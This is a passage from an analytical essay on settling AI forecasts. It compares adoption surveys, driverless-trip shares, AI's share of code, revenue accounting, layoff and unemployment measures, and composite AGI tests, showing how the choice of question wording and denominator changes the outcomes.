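The economists who described the jump think question wording explains most of an older gap between worker and firm surveys. In worker surveys, 35% to 40% of Americans used AI on the job, while the Census found that 5% to 7% of firms used it. European statistical agencies ask firms about eight specific AI technologies, and about five times as many firms there use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the Census figure for early 2025 implies that about 34% of US firms were using AI for some purpose.

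The new Census question found only half as many users as this argument predicts, although the argument is a good one. Starting from the October 2025 figure of 10%, the same method predicts 45%, which widens the gap. The economists suggest that a list of specific technologies picks up uses that a single general question misses. If so, the next improvement to the survey could raise the figure again without any change in what firms do.

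The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, this time because an executive order had renamed AI. Businesses now report whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Willison wondered whether the new name would affect the answers. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of all US firms reporting use at 24.6% in the last survey before the change, 24.2% in the next, and 25.0% in the one after that, which covers the two weeks to November 1. The new name seems to have made little difference. A year earlier the share was 17.3%.

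Firms have been good at predicting this number. The Census Bureau also asks about their plans for the next six months, and at the start of 2025 about 9% expected to be using AI by the middle of the year. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use at the end of June matched that forecast. It also reported that over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and actual use in late June was 21.7%.

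The choice of denominator matters as much as the wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. TechInformed reports that, around the same time, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A forecast that "half of American business" would use AI by the end of 2025 could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on which figure is used.

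Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks the share of its customers that pay for AI products. This measure fits the case for deployment shares better than any survey, because a payment is stronger evidence than a survey answer. The share was 46.6% when Ramp published its criticism of the Census question, and it had passed half by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But the measure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and Ramp's customers may not resemble American firms in general.

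A firm can also count as a user while hardly using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The share of firms using AI is therefore a weak indicator for forecasts about how much work AI does.

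### Driverless trips

AI's share of ride-hailing is easier to measure, because the car does all the driving and nobody has to remember how much they used it. LEAP asks about the percentage of US ride-hailing trips in vehicles at "Level 4" or above on the scale set by the engineering society SAE. Such a vehicle needs no human intervention while it is driving itself, though it may do so only in certain places or conditions.

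Even the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips is partly an estimate, because nobody publishes an official total for all trips. LEAP's organizers used public data, mostly on Uber and Lyft, to estimate that there were about 13.6 million a day in 2024. In April 2025 Waymo, then the only company offering paid driverless rides in the United States, reported more than 250,000 a week, or about 36,000 a day. Dividing Waymo's daily figure by the estimated total gives 0.27%.

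When the organizers combined the experts' probability distributions, the median was 7.1% for 2027 and 19.2% for 2030. Goldman Sachs projects about 8% in 2030.

The newest figure for Waymo is a target of one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles*. If Waymo meets it and the total number of rides has not changed, its share will be about 1%. To reach 7.1% in 2027, driverless cars would have to provide almost seven million rides a week.

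The total could easily change, though. If driverless taxis become cheap, people may take them instead of driving their own cars, and those trips would add to both the numerator and the denominator. Some Waymo rides go through Uber's app, so a resolver who adds up the companies' reports could count them twice.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In 12 months, he added, AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. The forecast has a number and a date, but it also shows how a simple share can be ambiguous. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or what would count as code.

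*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects Amodei's later statements. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Several news articles reported the claim without the qualification.

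Redwood Research thought AI actually wrote about 50% of the lines merged at Anthropic, meaning lines added to a shared code base that colleagues may use or the company may deploy. On a minority of teams, the share was around 90%. Including single-use scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

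Three months later, people at Anthropic publicly gave different figures for how much of the company's code AI wrote. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson said the share was between 70% and 90%. Figures from outside the leading AI companies were much lower.

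| What the share covers | Date | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, all of Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged lines, some Anthropic teams | October 2025 | About 90% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | October 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code at Anthropic, according to a spokesperson | January 2026 | 70–90% | Nolan |
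| Code at Anthropic, according to Cherny | January 2026 | "Pretty much 100%" | Nolan |
| Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% | Nolan |
| Python functions on GitHub, United States | Study published January 2026 | About 29% | Nolan |

If Amodei meant code in general, which is the plainest reading, his forecast was badly wrong. Redwood Research more charitably assumed he meant code at Anthropic, chose merged code as the fairest measure, and concluded that the forecast was still probably false. It also guessed that a reasonable version would come true 9 to 15 months after he made it. That guess looks about right, since the spokesperson's range, given after about ten months, reaches 90% only at its upper end. Amodei's forecast was some months too early for Anthropic, a much smaller error than the one he made about the industry.

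Redwood Research also estimated how much credit it deserved for doubting Amodei. If he thought there was an even chance of reaching 90% within four and a half months, he presumably gave it about a 65% chance within six, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. Redwood Research says it would have earned "a little over 1 bit" more than he did, a fairly small edge given how heated the argument was. One bit is a factor of two, so Redwood Research must have given the actual outcome a chance of slightly more than 70%.

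### More code, same people

Even an exact figure for AI's share of merged lines would not show what had happened to the programmers. Suppose a company's programmers write 100 lines a day. After they start using AI, they still write 100 lines, and AI adds another 900. AI's share is 90%, but it has replaced none of the programmers' work. If AI had instead taken over 90 of the original 100 lines, its share would also be 90%, but the programmers would be writing only 10 lines a day.

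If people write H lines of code and AI writes A, AI's share s is A / (A + H). If H stays the same, AI has to write H × s / (1 − s) lines to reach a given share. With 100 human lines, AI has to write 100 lines to reach 50%, 900 to reach 90%, and 9,900 to reach 99%. AI code takes little effort to produce, so a company can get close to any share it likes without changing how much its people write. Amodei made a related point when he complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

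The company's productivity gain depends on how valuable the extra code is. Redwood Research guesses that a 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate lots of code of very low value. A reader of its post disagreed, arguing that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they merge and that less than a fourfold gain would be surprising.

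We can reduce this disagreement to one number, w, the value of an average line of AI code relative to a human line. Output rises from 100 to 100 + 900w, so it doubles if w is one ninth and quadruples if w is one third. Redwood Research must therefore think w is less than one ninth, while the reader thinks it is at least one third. Both accept that AI writes 90% of the code, so that figure doesn't help decide between them.

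Music has the same problem on a larger scale. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that proportion still holds, real listeners' plays of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so part of the gap between uploads and streams comes from its policy rather than listeners' taste.

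Upload counts could support a prediction that AI would make half of new music by 2026, while stream counts could support a prediction that hardly anyone would listen to it. Supporters of deployment shares can fairly say that their own argument favors streams as the measure. Uploading a track costs almost nothing, and nobody has to like it. Listening takes people's time, just as a taxi ride takes their money, and they are more careful about how they spend either.

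### Denominators that move

Some shares depend on what users decide to try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, systems that carry out a job in many steps, complete the research tasks they are given. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. These figures count only the tasks that researchers handed to the agents, so they don't measure AI's share of all OpenAI's research.

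Suppose a research team has 100 tasks a week, and its agents can do 40 of them. If the researchers hand over everything, the success rate is 40%. If they learn which tasks suit the agents and hand over only 50, including all 40 that the agents can do, the rate rises to 80% even though the agents haven't improved. The rate can also stay flat while the agents accomplish more, because researchers who trust a better model may give it harder work.

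The mix of tasks also affects the results. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, so a month with more monitoring would look better. Keeping to tasks of two to four hours removes some of this variation, and a doubling in seven months is large enough that the agents have very likely improved, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI could keep the mix constant by giving its agents the same tasks every month, but that would be a benchmark instead of a measure of real activity.

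Revenue figures depend on how sales are counted, though revenue seems safer as a measure because customers choose what to buy and a company's accountants add it up. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a full year, was $70 billion. The next month, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fortune summarized in December.

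If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model and the cloud company keeps $40, OpenAI can report sales of either $100 or $60. The customer has used the same amount of AI either way. A question about whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would pass $60 billion in 2026 could therefore resolve YES or NO depending on the accounting. AI Digest's revenue question for 2025 added up the sales of several companies, and such a total can mix the two methods unless the rule specifies one.

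### When people are slow to use what works

The most common objection to deployment shares is that slow adoption can produce false negatives for years after AI is able to do a job. LEAP's panelists listed reasons for delay, including regulation, cost and the difficulty of reorganizing a company. They noted that the employees who have to do the reorganizing may be reluctant if they expect AI to replace them.

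There is good evidence that capability isn't the only thing limiting AI use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that use of generative AI is "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers do. If AI can help one accountant with a tax return, it can presumably help the accountant at the next desk, who isn't using it. While the record score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 38% to 98% in 2026, the share of work hours spent using AI fell from 6.3% to 5.3% between the two most recent surveys.

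Supporters reply that this is an error only if the goal is to measure what AI can do. An official who wants to know how AI will affect productivity or jobs needs to know how much people use it, and if they use it little, a low share is the right answer. Supporters can also question whether adoption is slow. According to the Harvard University tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But that comparison counts anyone who uses AI for work at all, and it would look less impressive if it measured hours of use.

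They also argue, to people who do care about capability, that low use may reveal weaknesses that tests miss. A firm that tries AI and goes back to its old methods has probably learned something. But a low share doesn't show whether firms tried AI and gave up or never tried it. In the worked example, a NO on deployment lowered belief in the target only from 30% to 21%.

A forecaster could also allow for the delay if it were predictable. The Census figures are encouraging because firms' plans matched their later use twice in a row. But those plans cover only the next six months and whether a firm uses AI at all. They don't show how long it takes to get from a capable model to 18% of the country's work hours.

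The best way around the delay is probably to ask about early adopters. Driverless cars' share of trips in San Francisco responds to better technology much sooner than their share nationwide, and Anthropic's programmers started using AI heavily well before most others did. But such figures often come from the companies themselves. In the dispute over Amodei's forecast, only his employees knew how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing.

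## The case for measuring displaced jobs

Anyone can look up the US unemployment rate without knowing someone at an AI company such as Anthropic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it every month and did so for decades before anyone wanted to settle forecasts about AI. Forecasters who use such figures are usually trying to measure a displacement rate, the number or fraction of jobs, hires or work hours lost because of AI.

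The best argument for measuring displaced jobs is that many people mean the replacement of paid human work when they talk about advanced AI. The definitions used in three forecasting studies refer to human work and not to test scores. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about the share of all paid tasks that AI could take over. The Forecasting Research Institute told its panel that an AI system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it outperforms good professionals on at least 90% of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

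Employment figures are also harder to rig than benchmark scores or sales figures, because AI companies have little influence over a national survey of households. And jobs matter whether or not they are evidence of what AI can do. A finance minister who has to budget for unemployment benefits, for example, wants to forecast almost exactly what these figures measure, the number of people out of work.

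Statistics agencies count people without work but don't record what replaced them, so a forecast about jobs lost "because of AI" is hard to settle. The question writer has to ignore the cause or find someone to judge it.

### Where a lost job shows up

Suppose an insurance company starts using AI to process claims that 100 clerks used to handle. If the company lays them off and cites AI, they appear in counts of layoffs attributed to AI. Those who look for work also count as unemployed, but those who give up looking leave the labor force, and the unemployment rate excludes them. Any who become nursing assistants show up only as a change in employment by occupation.

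The company could also keep all 100 clerks and stop hiring. Applicants would then lose out, but layoff counts don't include them because they never worked there. A hiring freeze can shrink a workforce quickly. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that 2.1% of US workers quit their jobs in October 2026. A company that lost workers at that rate every month and replaced none of them would be 22% smaller after a year, without laying anyone off.

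Even the two most familiar official measures, the unemployment rate and the number of people with jobs, can conflict. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. But the number of people with jobs also fell, by 123,000, while the adult population grew by about 1.2 million. Unemployment fell because labor-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. If participation had stayed the same and no more people had found work, unemployment would have been about 5.0%.

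Economists disagreed about whether this was good news. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) writes that unemployment fell for "the wrong reason", but also quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the jobs report "awesomely strong". Weinberg thinks the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want one already have one.

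AI is not a very good explanation for the fall in labor force participation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports little net change since January, so most of the fall must have come around the turn of the year. If AI spreads gradually, its effect should be more gradual than that. The number of people outside the labor force who want a job also dropped by 547,000 in November. Still, participation is a useful measure because it captures people who stop looking for work. The Forecasting Research Institute has a tournament question on participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that resolves in 2030, though retirement and longer schooling could also determine the outcome.

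Official figures can also change after a question closes. The BLS first put job growth in September 2026 at 60,000 and later cut that to 3,000. A question about whether employers added at least 50,000 jobs that month would have resolved YES on the first figure and NO on the revised one. The BLS has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting the data.

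### Every task or every occupation

When advanced AI is defined in terms of human work, small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks some participants when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labor".

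In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, respondents gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the even-chance date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation.

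The order of the questions may explain part of the 69-year gap. Before giving a date for full automation, participants estimated when AI could do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs first, such as surgery, may have led them to give a later date for full automation.

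The words "every" and "all" also make the date depend on the hardest cases. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50, so going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years.

| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Every occupation | 122 years after the survey |
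| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

The date in the last row is the median forecast for when most of the institute's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The definition leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks, yet the date is slightly later than 2047, the date AI Impacts got for every task. Different people answered, but it is hard to believe that the wordings measure one stable opinion.

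AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and giving a range. On that analysis, researchers think full automation has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range is more honest than a single year, but this one averages two inconsistent sets of answers without explaining why they differ.

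The AI Impacts survey also told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption", which weakens the best argument for counting jobs. Under that instruction, full automation of labor could arrive while everyone still has a job. Supporters can reply that employers would not ignore machines that did the work better and more cheaply, so employment would eventually have to respond. That reply seems right for a forecast about 2100 but helps much less with one about 2030.

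Feasibility is hard to check, too. The researchers surveyed in 2018 thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks and would be able to do 40% within five years. No official statistic measures that share, so the forecast remained unsettled when the five years ended in 2023.

### Forecasts of unemployment

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs uses an official statistic, the unemployment rate. On May 28, 2025, Axios reported that he had told it AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". The unemployment forecast is easier to check than his prediction about code, but it has no probability attached, and "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. Eighteen months later, unemployment is 4.0%, so the spike did not come within one year, though it could still come by May 2030.

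The labor force was 170.5 million in November 2026. At that size, 10% unemployment would mean about 17.1 million people out of work, 10.2 million more than there were that month. Unemployment would have to rise by about 243,000 people a month to reach that level by May 2030. At 20% unemployment, 34.1 million people would be out of work.

A question with a threshold of 10% unemployment could resolve YES because of a recession unrelated to AI, even if Amodei was wrong about AI. US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, after a financial crisis, and passed 14% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses.

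The consultancy McKinsey expects many workers to be displaced but does not necessarily expect high unemployment. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending partly on how fast employers adopt automation. The paper also says the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. A question about how many people have to change occupations might not distinguish this view from Amodei's, since both involve millions of people. The unemployment rate would distinguish them, provided that job losses caused by a recession are not attributed to AI.

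Economists have trouble forecasting job growth even one month ahead. They expected US employers to add about 90,000 jobs in November 2026, and the BLS reported a loss of 6,000. That error of about 96,000 is tiny next to total employment, but it is many times larger than most estimates of AI's monthly effect.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

One way to decide whether AI caused a layoff is to accept the employer's stated reason. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Under that rule, the count is enough to settle a question about whether at least 100,000 people have lost their jobs because of AI.

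Averaged over 42 months, the total is about 5,000 layoffs a month. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), which restates BLS figures. At that level, layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of all layoffs, or one in 320. In October, Goldman counted about 1,200, and Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, gives total layoffs that month as 1.567 million, so the ratio was one in 1,300. To reach Amodei's lower figure of 10%, unemployment would have to rise every month by more people than employers said they had laid off because of AI in the entire 42 months.

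The same layoffs can look alarming or trivial depending on the denominator. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 of the job cuts they announced in May 2026, about 40% of the total. But most layoffs are never announced. If total layoffs in May were close to September's 1.6 million, the cuts blamed on AI were about 2.4% of them.

By October the firm's count had fallen to 1,265, a thirtieth of the May figure, although AI had not become less capable. A few large companies can dominate a month's announcements, so the answer to a question about a single month would depend heavily on when those companies made theirs.

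Employers may also give the wrong reason. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Lichtenberg reports that among IT companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US stock index, more than half of those that had reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labor together on their earnings calls. A company worried about its reputation may instead describe job cuts caused by AI as a reorganization. Counts based on announcements also miss hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises, and teams that shrink as people leave.

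Sometimes the reason for a layoff is ambiguous even if the employer is honest. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, pointed out that employers can cut jobs to fund AI without AI taking over the work. If a company fires 500 people to pay for data centers, AI caused the layoffs, but the layoffs are not evidence that AI can do those people's work.

Goldman has tried to estimate the effect without relying on announcements. It estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI as of June 2026, roughly twice the average number of layoffs attributed to AI. It also found that parts of the economy that use AI more tend to have weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment. This correlation is statistically significant, but industries that adopt AI quickly differ from others in many ways. In August, Goldman's researchers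 described the effects as visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If companies are replacing people by not hiring them, the effect should be clearest among those looking for their first jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate.

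Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap comes from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, so a count of layoffs would have missed the whole effect.

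The same study finds no widespread displacement across the economy. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. The 21-point difference in growth therefore amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. That is a serious loss for the people affected but would be easy to miss in a national total.

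The study's best-known number has changed twice. The original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% relative decline, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16% that November. Both figures adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The latest figure, 19%, comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. The simpler comparison gives 15% on the data behind the original 13%, so four points of the increase from 13% to 19% reflect growth in the effect and two come from the change in method. A forecaster who had bet on the figure in the study's next version would have been betting partly on that change in method.

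It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap. Some of the best evidence that it did comes from Anthropic data, which the researchers used to see whether people handed tasks over to Claude models or got help with them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but not where they mostly got help. High interest rates can't easily explain that pattern.

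Critics have proposed interest rates as the cause, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, this time in firms they could follow from 2018. Young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, and 17.8 points lower after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They also argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring suffered so much more. This is a fairly strong reply, but their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work.

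Other critics point to remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap to 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler found a much larger reduction using online profiles and job advertisements, and the difference in data may explain the disagreement.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes the most difference. It cuts the gap to 9.1 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it cuts the gap to 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, this adjustment is correct and AI's effect is small. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

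Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was also falling relative to the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, up to late 2022, reversed the pandemic rise. AI might explain only the remaining 17, which took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level.

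The payroll sample may not represent the country, because it has too many large firms and excludes any that opened or closed during the period. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Much of the widening came later, so newer national data could still show a clear gap.

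Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they have not estimated a causal effect. Their evidence shows that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind at the firms they studied, and it makes AI a likely contributor. But answering a displacement question requires the number of jobs AI has taken, which their evidence does not provide.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

Researchers can also look for missing hires by comparing employment with its past trend. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo helped to found after serving as commerce secretary, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the old trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about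 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The institute gives the same explanation as the payroll study, that employers are hiring fewer workers rather than laying people off. But its researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. Suppose white-collar jobs would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, perhaps because of an aging population. Over about seven years, that would lower the expected number of jobs by more than a million and shrink the gap to about 400,000. A forecast that AI would leave the country "a million jobs below trend" could therefore be true or false depending on how the trend was estimated from data that predates ChatGPT.

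Irwin reports that job openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, even though these kinds of work seem most vulnerable to AI. But employers don't fill every vacancy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs they have little intention of filling.

### The same economy, different answers

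Suppose someone had asked whether AI would displace US workers by late 2026. The table applies eight possible rules for settling that question to the latest figures. The thresholds are invented but plausible.

| Rule | Latest figure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is higher than a year earlier | 4.0%, down from 4.5% | NO |
| Labor-force participation is lower than a year earlier | 61.8%, down from 62.5% | YES |
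| Employers have attributed at least 100,000 layoffs to AI | 208,000 | YES |
| Employers attribute at least 1% of all layoffs to AI | About 0.3% | NO |
| Employment in the most exposed occupations is below its November 2022 level | About 4% above | NO |
| Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is at least 10% below what it would be had it kept pace | 19% below | YES |
| White-collar employment is at least 1 million below its old trend | 1.5 million below | YES |
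| A study shows that AI caused a net loss of at least 1 million US jobs | None of the studies above does | NO |

These figures are consistent, since a country can have low unemployment, few layoffs and a shortage of first jobs for graduates at the same time. A forecaster who expected that could still be marked wrong if the question writer chose unemployment as the measure. Using the participation rule would mean making the opposite mistake, attributing to AI a fall in participation that it probably did not cause.

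### Jobs that AI adds and losses that come late

A net measure also has to count the jobs AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the trend in construction as a whole. The 208,000 attributed layoffs shouldn't simply be subtracted from that figure, because the two measure different things. The construction figure is an estimate of extra employment at one time, much of which ends when the buildings are finished. The layoff figure adds up announcements over several years and leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI. The construction jobs are also unlikely to go to laid-off workers such as graphic designers.

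AI can increase employment even in the occupation it automates. Suppose it lets each translator do twice as much work and the price of a translation halves. If customers then buy 40% more translation, the industry needs only 70% as many translators (1.4 divided by 2). If they buy twice as much, it needs the same number, and if they buy three times as much, it needs 50% more. AI does the same share of the work on each page in all three cases. Forecasting jobs therefore requires predicting how customers will respond to lower prices, which no test of an AI system can measure.

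Slow adoption delays job losses just as it holds down deployment shares, and the delay may be longer for jobs because many employers will wait for people to leave instead of firing them. In the payroll study, the gap that opened soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms used AI seriously, is harder to attribute to AI than its widening since 2025.

A later deadline allows for the delay but gives other causes more time to affect the indicator. In the earlier example, the target has a 30% probability. If the indicator is a large rise in unemployment, the chance of such a rise within two years might be 20% if AI reaches the target and 5% if it doesn't. A NO would then lower belief in the target from 30% to 27%, while a YES would raise it to 63%. Over ten years, the chances might be 70% and 25%, because employers would have had more time to adapt and a recession would also be more likely. A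 NO would then lower belief to 15%, and a YES would raise it to 55%.

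## The case for composite tests and human judges

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The last two test practical work on a computer. Someone who forecast only one of these scores would think general AI had almost arrived if they chose FrontierMath, or was less than halfway there if they chose AutomationBench. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which lists these scores, points out that no test for artificial general intelligence is generally accepted.

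People who want to forecast general ability without relying on one number can use a composite test, which requires several very different feats from the same system, or let informed people look at all the evidence and decide.

A composite test is better than a single benchmark at confirming that general AI has arrived, but worse at showing that it hasn't. In the earlier worked example, the benchmark had a 0.9 chance of a YES if AI reached the target and a 0.4 chance if it didn't. If a question requires a YES on four such benchmarks, and they err independently, those chances become 0.66 and 0.03. A YES then raises belief in the target from 30% to 92%, compared with 49% for one benchmark. A NO lowers belief only to 13%, compared with 7% for one benchmark.

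### One system, four feats

The best-known composite test is Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). A single system has to meet four conditions, each of which a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The system must also be "unified", which rules out four specialized programs in one package. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees while playing a video game.

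| Part | What the rule requires | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably passing a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest no longer exists, but a model passed another Turing test in 2026 |
| Winograd schemas | At least 90% on a robust version | Several systems beat 90% on the original by 2019 |
| SAT mathematics | A 75th-percentile score from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Today's models can easily get the score, but outsiders can't check the training data |
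| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Exploring all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Specialized programs can do it, but usually take longer |

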